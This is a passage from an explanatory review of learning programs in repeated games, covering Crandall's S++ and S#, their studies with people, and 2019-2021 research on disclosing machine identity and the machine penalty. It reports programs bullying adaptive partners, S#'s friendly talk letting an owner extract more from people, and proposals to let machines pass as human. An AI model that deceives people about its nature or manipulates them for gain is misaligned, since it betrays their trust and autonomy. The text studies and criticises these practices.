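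The two groups also cooperated in different ways. Where cooperation was common, people mostly played tit for tat or the harshest trigger strategy. The programs mostly learned win-stay, lose-shift or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two programs that play win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The last row of the table above suggests how programs learn this strategy. If both happen to cooperate after mutual defection, they learn to do so again, but they learn nothing about what to do after mutual cooperation, so they still defect then.

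Part of this comes from the training rather than from Q-learning itself. When Kasberger and colleagues trained the programs in larger groups with changing partners, the win-shift, lose-shift strategy disappeared and the harshest trigger strategy became common. People still cooperated more than the programs did, and the paper leaves open whether a different design could make the programs cooperate as much as people.

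Slow learning is the more serious obstacle for a program that has to deal with people, because nobody will play even a thousand rounds while it learns.

### Why regret is a poor guide

The regret-minimising programs behind the poker victories have a related weakness. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) illustrates it with 20 rounds against tit for tat. The paper divides the usual payoffs by five, and the table converts them back.

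| Strategy | Average payoff | Average regret | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1.2 | 0 | 1.8 |

The constant cooperator's regret of 2 is the extra payoff it would have earned by defecting against the same moves. The constant defector earned 5 once and 1 nineteen times, less than half the cooperator's total. Yet its regret is zero, a perfect score, because no other move would have earned more against the 19 defections it provoked.

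Crandall's alternative, disappointment, compares what a player earned with what its best available strategy would have earned, given how the partner would have reacted to that strategy. A higher payoff against a given partner therefore always means lower disappointment. But a program cannot calculate its disappointment during a game against a stranger, because it doesn't know how the stranger would have reacted to other strategies.

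No program can guarantee low disappointment, either. Crandall describes a partner that cooperates for 100 rounds, then keeps cooperating only if the other player's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence. Otherwise it defects for ever. A player who knew the sequence could enter it, start defecting, and earn close to 5 a round from then on, while any other player can count on only 1. Crandall therefore aimed lower, at a program that quickly does well against the kinds of partners researchers had built: fixed strategies, reinforcement learners such as Q-learning, and programs that choose among experts.

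### How S++ works

An expert here is a complete strategy that the program can follow for a while and then drop. Some experts lead by proposing a deal and enforcing it, and others follow a partner who leads. It is hard to find the right expert before the game ends. Crandall devised a method for narrowing the choice and added it to four existing programs. Adding it to S, short for satisficing (settling for what is good enough), produced S++. The steps below follow the version that Crandall and colleagues used with people, applied to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

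Before the first round, S++ looks for outcomes the two players might agree on. It weights its own payoff by ω (omega), a number between 0 and 1, and its partner's by 1 − ω, then picks the outcome with the highest weighted sum. It repeats this for several values of ω. In this table and the rest of the section, the first number in each pair is S++'s payoff.

| ω | (0, 5) | (3, 3) | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | Outcome chosen |
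|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | (0, 5) |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1 | (5, 0) |

Any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to mutual cooperation, and there is no weight that leads to mutual defection. S++ then adds compromises in which the players alternate between two of the outcomes that the weights produce, with average payoffs of (1.5, 4), (2.5, 2.5) and (4, 1.5). It ignores longer cycles because a partner would find them hard to follow. Nobody has to tell the program which action counts as cooperation, so the same procedure works in other games, including those with several moves in each round.

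**Turning compromises into experts.** S++ keeps five of the compromises. One is the most equal, here (3, 3). Two are the best for each player that still give the other at least its maximin payoff of 1. These are (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4), because (5, 0) and (0, 5) leave one player with 0. S++ picks the remaining two to spread the set as widely as possible. Each compromise yields two experts, a follower that plays its part regardless of what the partner does and a trigger strategy that plays its part and punishes a partner who doesn't. The other three experts are the maximin strategy, a strategy the paper calls preventative, and a small learning program that models the partner and plays the best reply.

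Many older strategies closely resemble one of these thirteen experts. The trigger strategy for (3, 3) resembles generous tit for tat, and its follower always cooperates. The trigger strategy for (4, 1.5) demands an unequal share, much like Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies.

A trigger strategy must punish for long enough that the partner doesn't gain overall by breaking the deal. If the deal is (3, 3), a partner who defects gains 2 points over the agreed payoff. The trigger strategy then defects, which holds the partner to at most 1 point a round, 2 fewer than the deal would have given.

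| | Partner's total since the defection | Total under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Round of the defection | 5 | 3 |
| After one round of punishment | 6 | 6 |
| After two rounds of punishment | 7 | 9 |

One round of punishment only cancels the gain, so a partner would lose nothing by trying again. After two rounds the partner is 2 points worse off, and the trigger strategy can stop punishing and renew the offer.

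Enforcing an unequal deal takes longer because the partner has less to lose. Under (4, 1.5), the partner expects an average of 1.5 points per round, and punishment reduces that to 1. If it earned 5 points by defecting, seven rounds of punishment bring its total to 12, the same as eight rounds of the deal. The defection becomes a loss only after an eighth round of punishment.

**Dropping experts with low potential.** S++ calculates a potential for each expert, the average payoff it could reach if things go well. For a trigger strategy, this is S++'s own share of the deal, assuming the partner will accept because that is its best reply. S++ also keeps an aspiration level α, its current estimate of the average payoff it can earn, and considers only experts whose potential is at least α. In the 2014 version, α starts at the highest potential of any expert, so S++ first tries for the best result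 and considers experts with lower potential only after those with higher potential have failed.

**Following one expert and revising the aspiration.** S++ picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for *m* rounds. If the average payoff over those rounds was R, it then updates its aspiration:

α ← λ<sup>m</sup> α + (1 − λ<sup>m</sup>) R

Here λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the aspiration change more slowly. For example, if λ = 0.95 and *m* = 2, then λ<sup>m</sup> is 0.9025. If the aspiration is 3 and both players defect (R = 1), the new aspiration is 0.9025 × 3 + 0.0975 × 1 = 2.805. If they keep defecting, it continues to fall.

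| Updates | Rounds | Aspiration | Lowest payoff the program will now aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3, from mutual cooperation |
| 1 | 2 | 2.805 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.629 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.470 | 2.5, from taking turns |
| 14 | 28 | 1.476 | 1.5, from accepting exploitation |

If the aspiration had started at 4, only experts that try to exploit the partner would have qualified at first. Eight rounds of mutual defection would lower it to 2.99, and the fair deal would then qualify too. Crandall set λ to 0.99 in 2014, and at that rate the same drop takes 41 rounds. Once the players cooperate and earn 3 a round, the aspiration settles near 3, so nothing prompts the program to switch experts.

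The 2014 version also has a safety rule. S++ plays only the maximin strategy if its total payoff falls more than a fixed amount below what it would have earned by receiving the maximin payoff in every round.

Crandall tested the method against twelve kinds of partner in ten games. All four of the programs he improved came within 0.05 of their best expert's average payoff after 1,000 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, and did much better than their originals. He attributes most of the improvement to the shorter list of experts. The originals switched experts so often that partners could not understand them. A program that chooses among a few experts is predictable enough for its partner to adapt to it.

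A high aspiration level can also lower a program's payoffs. Against Bully, a fixed program that holds out for an unequal deal, one of the four improved programs did worse than its original version for the first 100 rounds. The best reply to Bully was an expert with a low potential, and the program's aspiration level took many rounds to fall that far.

### Twenty-five programs in 144 games

Crandall and colleagues later compared S++ with 24 other programs in all 144 kinds of two-player, two-action game, at lengths of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. At each length, they ranked the programs on six measures: average payoff over all games and partners, the share of partners against which a program earned more than any other program did, its worst relative result, its share of the population after 10,000 generations of simulated evolution, and its results in two kinds of elimination tournament. The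 table shows some of the resulting 18 ranks for each program.

| Program | Type | Rank by average payoff (100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds) | Mean of all 18 ranks | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | chooses among experts | 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1–2 |
| Manipulator | combines a leader, a learner and maximin | 3, 2, 3 | 3.7 | 2–8 |
| Bully | enforces an unequal deal | 3, 2, 1 | 4.8 | 1–20 |
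| S | S++ without its pruning of experts | 5, 5, 8 | 6.4 | 3–10 |
| M-Qubed | reinforcement learner | 14, 20, 4 | 13.2 | 3–21 |
| Q-learning | reinforcement learner | 17, 17, 7 | 14.4 | 4–20 |
| Generous tit for tat | enforces a fair deal | 11, 14, 22 | 15.3 | 8–23 |
| Exp3 | minimises regret | 19, 23, 11 | 17.2 | 6–25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | fixed rule | 9, 17, 24 | 17.6 | 9–25 |
| Random | tosses a coin | 24, 25, 25 | 24.4 | 23–25 |

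Generous tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift rank lower in longer games because, unlike the learning programs, they don't improve during play. As games get longer, Q-learning rises from 17th to 7th, and M-Qubed, which Crandall and Goodrich designed to balance optimism with caution, reaches 4th. Both improve far too slowly to be useful with people. S++ is the only program that ranks near the top at every game length and on every measure.

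The way S++ selects its experts seems to matter more than how good the experts are. Exp3 chose from the same kind of expert set and still finished behind generous tit for tat on average, while S++ with a simpler set averaged 6.1.

S++'s lead calls for some caution, because its own developer led the comparison and, as in Axelrod's tournaments, a program's rank depends on which others take part. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. Crandall mentions an earlier comparison of 16 programs in randomly generated games in which the best and the worst were only 0.07 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. S++'s place in the top two on all eighteen rankings is more persuasive than its first place, since a program tuned to a few games or partners could hardly have done so well on all of them.

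### Does bullying count?

Some of S++'s success comes from exploitation. Crandall and colleagues describe its play in Chicken, where each player wants to be the one who defects. When paired with a copy of itself, S++ first tries to get the larger share, but its partner does the same, so it switches to fair experts. When paired with Bully, it learns to accept the smaller share. When paired with a learning program that adapts to any partner, S++ learns to bully it and keeps doing so. The older program S did not do this consistently, because it changed experts too often to teach its partner to give in.

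In the version of Chicken that Crandall used in 2014, two cooperators get 0.84 each, while a lone defector gets 1.00 and leaves the cooperator with 0.33. A bully therefore gains 0.16 over mutual cooperation, while its victim loses 0.51. The victim's 0.33 is also its maximin payoff, the most it could have guaranteed itself. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the players' gains over their maximin payoffs, and bullying makes that product zero, so it is a complete failure of cooperation by that standard.

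S++ succeeds by the standard Crandall and colleagues put first, which is the payoffs a program earns for itself. Someone who sends a program to bargain for them presumably wants a good result, and a program that never presses its advantage may leave them with less than they could have had. S++ also learns from testing its partner, because it cannot know in advance whether that partner is easy to exploit or a copy of itself.

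A high rank shows only that a program earns high payoffs for itself among the 24 others. Bully is not cooperative, yet it ties with S++ for the highest average payoff in the longest games. S++ treats a partner fairly only when the partner is able and willing to resist. This is enough to produce cooperation between equals, but it does not protect a partner who adapts too readily, and it makes the first rounds with anyone else more hostile than necessary.

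### The first games with people

A program playing with people had to persuade them to cooperate within a few dozen rounds. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, estimated that participants would tolerate at most about 100 rounds. They first had eight learning programs each play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Only S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. Two others had settled on mutual defection by then, and the remaining five were still earning about as much as they would by playing randomly.

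They then recruited 58 people from a university campus, almost all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Each person played four games of 50 to 57 rounds without knowing how long each game would last. The partners were another person and three programs: S++, a model-based learner (an older kind of program that predicts the partner's next move from the last round and plays the best reply), and a program in the style of tit for tat. Participants could see both players' payoffs but not who or what they were playing with, and they earned between $5 and $15 depending on their results.

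The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken, Shapley's game and Chaos. Shapley's game is a relative of rock, paper, scissors in which players average a third of a point each if they play randomly and half a point if they take turns winning. The researchers designed Chaos so that the right action would not be obvious.

Pairs of S++ programs earned more than pairs of people overall, and the difference was clear in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chaos. The S++ pairs improved during each game, while the human pairs did not improve consistently and often failed to find a compromise. In Chicken, the S++ pairs wasted many early rounds trying to bully each other, and some had not reached the fair outcome by round 50. With human partners, S++ earned about as much as people did, and the model-based learner earned less.

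Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded that people could no longer assume they were better than machines at social games. The result for S++ pairs is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because two copies of the same program consider the same compromises and revise their aspirations by the same rule, whereas two human strangers may have different ideas of a fair deal. The games between S++ and people are a better test, and in those the program only matched people's own poor results.

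In their 2018 paper, Crandall and colleagues report an initial user study in which people, S++ and a model-based learner played four games of at least 50 rounds each. The design is so close to that of the 2014 experiment that the two may share data. This time they counted how often both players chose the Nash bargaining solution, which S++ and its human partners did in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. S++ cooperated reliably with copies of itself, but people did not cooperate consistently with one another.

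A possible reason is that S++ starts with a high aspiration, which makes it demanding just when a person is forming a first impression. Hilbe and colleagues' participants had withheld cooperation from demanding programs even when this lowered their own payoffs. A slow-learning partner would eventually give in or teach S++ to lower its demands, but 50 rounds leave little time for either. The study did not test this explanation. Crandall and colleagues suspected a different cause, which was that S++ could not tell its partner what it was offering or understand its partner's offers.

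## 2018: S#, a learning program that talks to its partner

People cooperate more in repeated games when they can send each other messages, even if the messages are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. S++ could not use them, so Crandall and colleagues added that ability and called the new program S# (pronounced "S sharp"). In a game without messages, S# plays exactly like S++.

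Crandall and colleagues claimed that S# cooperates with people and with other programs at levels that rival cooperation between people. They wanted a program with three properties. Generality means it does well in many kinds of games. Flexibility means it can build a profitable relationship with an unfamiliar partner, by deterring one who would exploit it and winning over one who distrusts it. Learning speed means it does this within a few rounds, before a human partner loses patience. Tit for tat lacks generality and Q-learning lacks speed. S++ had all three properties when it played with other programs, but it did not consistently win people's cooperation. In the preprint of their paper, they list a fourth property, the ability to communicate in terms that people understand.

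### How S# speaks

Most learning programs contain nothing that could be turned into a helpful message to a person. A Q-learner's table, for example, might contain the numbers 9.85 and 10.3, which a partner couldn't read as a proposal. S++ is easier to put into words because it always follows one expert at a time, and most of its experts are plans that a person could describe, such as "we both cooperate, and I punish you if you don't".

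In the games with cheap talk, each player sends messages at the start of every round, before seeing the partner's. S# picks its messages from a fixed list of phrases, which had 19 entries in the final study. Crandall and colleagues wanted the messages to work in any game, to match what the program was about to do, and to make sense to people. They therefore avoided game-specific phrases and used ones about how well each player is doing compared with expectations, how fair a deal is, what each player should do next, and punishment and forgiveness.

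Each expert has a state machine that selects its phrases. The machine is a set of states, with rules for which event leads from one state to the next and which message S# sends with the change. The trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation starts by proposing the deal and threatening to punish a partner who breaks it. If the partner keeps to the deal, S# praises the partner. If the partner breaks it, S# complains and then checks whether the partner gained. If so, S# announces a punishment, gloats while it lasts, and then forgives the partner and renews the offer.

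The table shows how this could go in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where C is cooperate and D is defect. The partner defects in round 3 and keeps defecting for as long as S# does.| Round | What S# sends before the round | Moves (S#, partner) | Payoffs (S#, partner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposal to cooperate, with a threat | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Praise | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Praise | C, D | 0, 5 |
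| 4 | Complaint, and notice of punishment | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 5 | Gloating | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 6 | Forgiveness, and the proposal again | C, C | 3, 3 |

Like S++, S# needs two rounds of punishment to turn the defection into a loss. The partner can shorten this by cooperating sooner. If it cooperates in round 4 while S# defects, it gets 0. Its total for rounds 3 and 4 is then 5 points, compared with 6 under the deal, so S# can forgive it in round 5.

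S++ would make the same moves here with the same expert, but its partner would see two defections in rounds 4 and 5 and have to guess whether they were a punishment, an attempt at exploitation or the end of cooperation. S# announces that it is punishing its partner and later that it has finished.

S#'s messages are cheap talk, so the rules don't require them to be honest. Its proposals are usually reliable because they come from the plan its current expert is about to carry out. But S# can still switch experts later, as S++ does, if its payoffs are lower than expected.

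### How S# listens

S++ considers only experts whose potential, the average payoff they could reach, is at least its aspiration level. S# adds a second condition, that the expert must fit the last plan its partner proposed. In symbols, it chooses from the set

E(t) = { e in E<sub>cong</sub>(t) : ρ<sub>e</sub>(t) ≥ α(t) }

where E<sub>cong</sub>(t) contains the experts that fit the proposal in round *t*, ρ<sub>e</sub>(t) (the Greek letter rho) is the potential of expert *e*, and α(t) is the aspiration level. If no expert meets both conditions, S# drops the new one and chooses as S++ would.

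Suppose the aspiration level is 2.8. S++ would then consider experts that aim for mutual cooperation, with payoffs of (3, 3), and experts that aim for (4, 1.5), where S++ exploits its partner in every other round. If the partner has just proposed that both cooperate, S# considers only the experts for (3, 3). S# thus avoids the rounds that S++ might have spent trying to exploit its partner.

S# ignores any proposal that would give it a payoff below its aspiration. With an aspiration of 3.5, it would ignore an offer of mutual cooperation and keep trying to get more. It would also ignore a proposal of (1.5, 4), which favours the partner, until its aspiration had fallen to 1.5. So S# can still start out as demanding as S++, and a fair offer helps only once its aspiration has fallen far enough.

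### Two guards against dishonest partners

Both abilities give a dishonest partner new ways to exploit S#. If S# says it will cooperate in the next round, its partner can defect in that round. S# therefore stops sending messages if its partner repeatedly ignores its proposals. Crandall and colleagues add that people, too, use silence to punish someone or show displeasure.

Listening is risky because a partner could propose mutual cooperation in every round and then defect. S# would accept the proposal each time as long as its aspiration was 3 or lower, so the partner could exploit it for a while. To prevent this, S# listens less often the more its partner proposes one thing and does another.

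These guards limit how much a partner's messages influence S#, but do not directly change how it plays. A partner can gain from its first few false promises, but once S# stops heeding its messages, it still faces the trigger strategies and other defences of S++.

### The final study with people

Over three studies, 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last and most complete study, 66 volunteers played with each other and with S# through a computer interface that hid who or what their partner was. Players could send messages in only some of the games, and people had to choose their messages from the same list as S#.

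They played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game. Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018), in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, give these payoffs for the Alternator Game:

| | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 100, 40 | 35, 70 |
| **C** | 40, 100 | 40, 40 | 30, 45 |
| **B** | 70, 35 | 45, 30 | 10, 10 |

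The row player's best outcome is A and Z, and the column player's is C and X, each worth 100 to that player. If both try for their 100 in the same round, they play A and X and both get nothing. The best fair solution is to take turns getting 100, which gives each player an average of 70. Alternating between the two outcomes that give 70 and 35 averages only 52.5. No single action in this game is "cooperate", so the players have to agree on a pattern that lasts two rounds.

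Without messages, people did not often reach mutual cooperation (again meaning the Nash bargaining solution), either with each other or with S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair, across all three games. With messages, players also cooperated sooner, measured by the number of rounds before they had cooperated twice in a row.

Even without messages, pairs of S# programs cooperated as often as pairs that included a person did with messages. When the programs could exchange messages, they cooperated far more consistently than any pair that included a person.

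S# chose significantly more threats and hostile messages from the list than people did, while people chose more praise. This fits the design of the state machine, which adds a threat to its opening offer and answers every broken deal with a complaint. Even so, when participants rated their partner's intelligence, the clarity of its intentions and the usefulness of the messages on five-point scales, their ratings of S# and of people did not differ significantly.

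Participants also guessed whether their partner was human. Crandall and colleagues found no difference in how often they took S# and actual people for human. This result is much less impressive because all messages came from the fixed list, so a partner's wording could not reveal whether it was human. Participants could judge only by which phrases a partner chose and how it played. The sample was also small, with 36 pairings for each kind of pair that included a person, or about a dozen per game, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

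### Which messages matter

The final study compared messages with no messages, so it could not show which part of the talk helped. To separate what a program does from how it talks, Oudah and colleagues gave four styles of speech to each of two programs, S# and a more lenient one called EEE#, which choose among the same experts. The first style was friendly and followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. The second was neutral and stated only facts. The third was rude. It took credit for good results, blamed the partner for bad ones and called a partner who defected a "selfish traitor!" The fourth sent no messages but still took account of the partner's.

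Ninety-six people at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi each played four games of 50 rounds, half of them with versions of S# and half with versions of EEE#. They could write their own messages but could not reveal their identity or ask about their partner's. The fourth game, Endless, was new. In each of its four outcomes, one player would gain by switching actions, so play never settles if both players look only one step ahead.

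The silent versions of S# earned the least and got the least cooperation. The rude versions did better on both measures, although people liked S# less when it was rude than when it was friendly or neutral. The friendly style had almost no advantage over the neutral one on any measure, so the cooperation did not depend on friendly wording.

A second study, with 48 people at Brigham Young University, tested whether the messages helped because they contained plans. The researchers removed the friendly S#'s ability to propose plans and to understand its partner's proposals. This version kept its other friendly phrases but did no better than a silent one, while the full program outperformed both. Participants also said they understood the full program's intentions better.

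This is what one would expect from the theory of repeated games. Such a game has many stable arrangements, and the partner can learn from a proposal, but not from praise, which one to expect.

### Tough play and friendly words

In the same experiment, when a partner exploited them, S# retaliated in the next round 76 per cent of the time and EEE# only 27 per cent. People could often exploit EEE# without consequences, but had to cooperate with S# if they wanted high payoffs. S# therefore earned more than EEE#, and its human partners earned less than EEE#'s partners did.

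Oudah and colleagues also asked participants to rate their partner's character, say whether they would play with it again and pick which of their four partners they had liked best. S# did about as well on these questions as EEE# when it sent friendly or neutral messages, even though participants had earned less with S#. It did poorly when it sent rude messages or none. If this holds more widely, the owner of a program that communicates well can use it to take more from people without losing their goodwill.

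Their measure counts a partner as cooperating whenever the partner's move gave the program the highest payoff available, given the program's own move. This does not distinguish fair deals from unfair ones. In Chicken, for example, a partner who gives way to a bully counts as cooperating. The result shows that S# influenced people's choices, but not, by itself, that both sides benefited. The mutual-cooperation results from the 2018 paper are better evidence of that.

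### Sharing blocks

In the games so far, each player makes one choice per round. Crandall and colleagues also used the Block Game, in which each round has several moves. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A valid set is worth the sum of the numbers on its blocks, and a player with an invalid set loses points. The three squares form the most valuable set.

Both players can settle for moderate sets and get 18 points each, or one can take all the squares for 40 points while the other gets 10. They do better by taking turns with the squares, which gives them an average of 25 points each, but whoever accepts 10 points now has to trust the partner to let them have the squares in the next round. Cooperation can also fail within a round if one player takes the block that the other needs to complete the squares, and the other retaliates by preventing the first from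 getting a valid set either. Both then lose points.

Describing such a plan move by move would take a long message, and people do not usually talk that way. So the program used general descriptions, such as a proposal to cooperate or an announcement that one player would get the higher payoff, and relied on its partner to work out the moves. When a partner proposes a "fair" plan in such a game, S# can interpret that as a plan with payoffs close to the Nash bargaining solution.

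People played with a version called S#-, which could send messages but could not respond to the messages people sent. Messages still raised its payoffs substantially, as they did for pairs of people. This supports the idea that the method can work in games with more complicated rounds, at least for sending messages. The experiment did not test responding to messages, which is harder when the same word could refer to several sequences of moves. The researchers also ran S#- on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, so that people could play the game with it face to face.

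### Loyalty and kept promises

Crandall and colleagues found two differences, in loyalty and honesty, that help explain why pairs of S# programs did so much better than pairs of people. Once two players had cooperated for two rounds in a row, S# rarely broke off. Many people did, and almost always ended up with lower payoffs as a result. A sizable share of the participants also broke some of the promises they made in their messages, while S# typically did what it had proposed.

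The loyalty comes from the way S++ and S# choose experts. Each program keeps its current expert as long as its earnings meet its aspiration level. EEE, the older method behind EEE#, usually follows the expert with the best results so far but occasionally picks one at random. This helps a program discover better strategies, but it can also break up a working deal. Other selection methods with the same set of experts formed effective relationships in far fewer combinations of game and partner. S# had the best combined record of starting to cooperate early and then continuing.

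The researchers then estimated how well people would have done if they had behaved like S# in these two respects. They took the games that people had played with each other and assumed that everyone stayed loyal once cooperation was established and kept every promise, but otherwise behaved as before. With both changes, human pairs would have cooperated nearly as much as S# pairs did.

Loyalty alone has a large effect in such a calculation, because any pair that cooperates in two rounds early on gets a high score. Suppose two people first cooperate in rounds 9 and 10 of a 50-round game and then stop cooperating. If both had been loyal, they would have cooperated from round 9 to the end, which is 42 of the 50 rounds, or 84 per cent.

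The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes nothing else would have changed. People who found that their partner always kept promises might have trusted that partner sooner, or they might have taken advantage. Crandall and colleagues write in the preprint that loyal and honest people "would" have done nearly as well as S#, but in the journal they use the more cautious "could". Even so, much of the gap seems to come from cooperation that people achieved and then gave up, because the human pairs in the calculation nearly matched the S# pairs without the advantage that two copies of one program have in reaching agreement.

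### How much of a milestone?

In the preprint, Crandall and colleagues call S# the first algorithm that can quickly learn to cooperate with people in scenarios its designers had not anticipated. In the journal version, they say more cautiously that no earlier algorithm had matched human levels of cooperation in such a wide variety of games. In both versions, they present the result as a counterpart to computer victories in chess, Go and poker.

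But Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best players in the world, whereas S# matched volunteers who often failed to cooperate, which is a modest achievement. Without messages, human pairs rarely found the cooperative solution, and even with messages they did much worse than pairs of S# programs. The loyalty analysis partly answers this objection, because it shows that S# avoided two common and damaging human mistakes. When S# played with people, though, the people still made those mistakes, and these pairs did no better than two people.

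The generous programs in the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues had already won people's cooperation in about two-thirds of rounds, without sending any messages. But they were designed for the prisoner's dilemma and would have been useless in the Alternator Game. The case for S# as a milestone therefore depends on its ability to play many different games.

Crandall and colleagues tested S# with people in five games. They had "some confidence" that the results would carry over to other games, because the five represent different classes of conflict and because S# also did well with other programs in every class of two-player, two-action game and in several more complex ones. Their earlier results weaken this argument, because S++ also had the best record with other programs but seldom reached the cooperative solution with people. The five games are the only direct evidence that success with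 programs predicts success with people once the program can talk.

The fixed list of messages is another limitation. Both sides had the same phrases, but S# had been designed around them, while people lost most of their usual ways of persuading and reassuring each other. In the Abu Dhabi study, participants could write freely, and proposals from S# still influenced them. But that study had no pairs of people for comparison, so it does not show whether S# would do as well as humans who talk in their own words. Programs that can hold a free conversation came later, with large language models.

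S# also needs the complete rules of the game before it starts, including its partner's payoffs, because it uses them to calculate compromises. Even in a scenario that the designers "had not anticipated", the program receives these rules in full at the start. The human players knew the payoffs too, so the comparison with them was fair. Outside the laboratory, a seller rarely knows how much a buyer is willing to pay. A program with the wrong payoffs could propose a deal that is fair by its own calculations but insulting to its partner, or punish a partner who gained nothing.

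Crandall and colleagues reply that games of this kind cover the vast majority of the cooperation problems that psychologists, economists and political scientists study. They also argue that the method does not depend on simple payoff tables. In a model where two players with unequal payoffs share the energy resources of a small power grid, it found compromises ranging from equal deals to deals that favour one side, much as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. They left games with more than two players, hidden information or payoffs that change from round to round to future work. Trigger strategies would be especially hard to use with a third player, because defecting to punish one partner may also hurt another who has kept the deal.

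The participants in the final study also did not know they were playing with a machine. People who knew might have judged the same offers and threats differently, and a study published in 2019 tested this.

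## 2019 to 2021: disclosure and the exploitation of cooperative machines

In 2018 Google presented Duplex, a voice assistant that phones restaurants and hairdressers to make bookings. It says "um" and "ah" like a human caller, and its early calls passed as human. Critics called this deceitful, and some demanded that machines identify themselves before any conversation begins. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) measured how much such a rule would reduce cooperation between people and machines in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*.

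### What disclosure cost

The researchers recruited 698 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma of at least 50 rounds. Half played with another person and half with S++, the program that learns which expert to follow and cannot send messages. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

| | Told that the partner is human | Told that the partner is a bot |
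|---|---|---|
| **Partner is human** | 170 people | 180 people |
| **Partner is S++** | 160 people | 188 people |

With these four groups, the researchers could separate the effect of what people believed about their partner from the effect of how the partner played.

People cooperated with S++ in 46 per cent of rounds and with other people in 41 per cent, mostly because cooperation between people declined during the game while cooperation with S++ stayed steady. But participants cooperated about ten percentage points less if they believed that their partner was a bot, and this gap lasted through all 50 rounds. S++ therefore did better than a human partner when people thought it was human, but worse when they knew it was a bot. In that case it matched human partners only late in the game, after cooperation between people had declined. Researchers now call this reluctance to cooperate with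 bots the machine penalty, and *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that some language-model agents can avoid it.

Cooperation in round 1 hardly depended on what people had been told about their partner, and the small difference could be due to chance. This does not fit very well with Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' description of the effect as a prejudice that people bring with them, since people who simply expected less of bots should have held back from the start. The gap opened in round 2, once people had seen a move and could respond to it. Believing that the partner was human then multiplied the odds of cooperating by about 1.6, while a partner's cooperation in round 1 multiplied them by about 2.7.

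The program's own learning may have reduced cooperation further. S++ started with an aspiration level of 3, and people's defections lowered it, which made the program less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The level fell further with people who knew they were playing with a bot than with people who did not, and it stayed much higher in simulated games between two copies of S++.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people do better if they treat it like a human. These participants behaved essentially like those who had received no advice. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with bots also earned more (a correlation of 0.58). S++ retaliates, so people who withhold cooperation from it tend to earn less.

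The experiment covers only one drawback of disclosure, and in other settings people may prefer to know they are dealing with a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues give the example of criticising a product or someone's performance, which may be easier when no human is there to take offence.

### Should machines be allowed to pass as people?

Given these results, the researchers consider whether people might sometimes permit machines to hide that they are not human. They think the people who deal with the machines must decide this, rather than companies or engineers, because anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. If those people know that disclosure makes cooperation worse, and value cooperation enough to be deceived for its sake, they may reasonably accept concealment.

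Consent is difficult to obtain, however. A machine can't ask the person on the phone for permission to pass as human, because asking would reveal that it is a machine. People would have to agree on a general policy in advance, and machines would later deceive them without asking again, including those who had objected to the policy. Asking each person in advance for a lasting preference would respect objectors better, but anyone who had agreed to be deceived would have a reason to wonder whether each caller was human.

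Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare concealing a machine's identity to blind auditions, in which musicians play behind a screen so that the jury cannot see their gender. Orchestras accept the screen, and it helps them hire better players. The researchers note that the screen also makes hiring fairer, but nobody owes fairness to a machine, so concealing its identity only increases efficiency and may disrespect the person dealing with it.

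A more important difference is that a jury knows there is a screen and holds no false belief about who is behind it, whereas the researchers told people in the experiment that S++ was human. They had no group to whom they said nothing. Their results therefore show the effect of a successful lie, rather than how people would treat a partner under an honest policy of concealment, when they would know that its nature was hidden.

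Such a policy could also hurt people. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, warn that if people can no longer tell whether a partner is human, they may treat real humans more exploitatively. The 2019 experiment gives some idea of this risk, because the 180 people whose human partners were labelled as bots cooperated less under that label.

A ten-point gain is a weak reason to deceive people on a large scale, at least until someone has tried honest alternatives. Before trying them, researchers had to find out why people cooperate less with machines.

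### Distrust and exploitation

Karpus and colleagues designed their study to distinguish defection out of fear from defection out of greed. If people distrust machines, they should expect less cooperation from a machine than from a human. If they are instead more willing to exploit machines, they should expect equal cooperation from both but defect more often against the machine.

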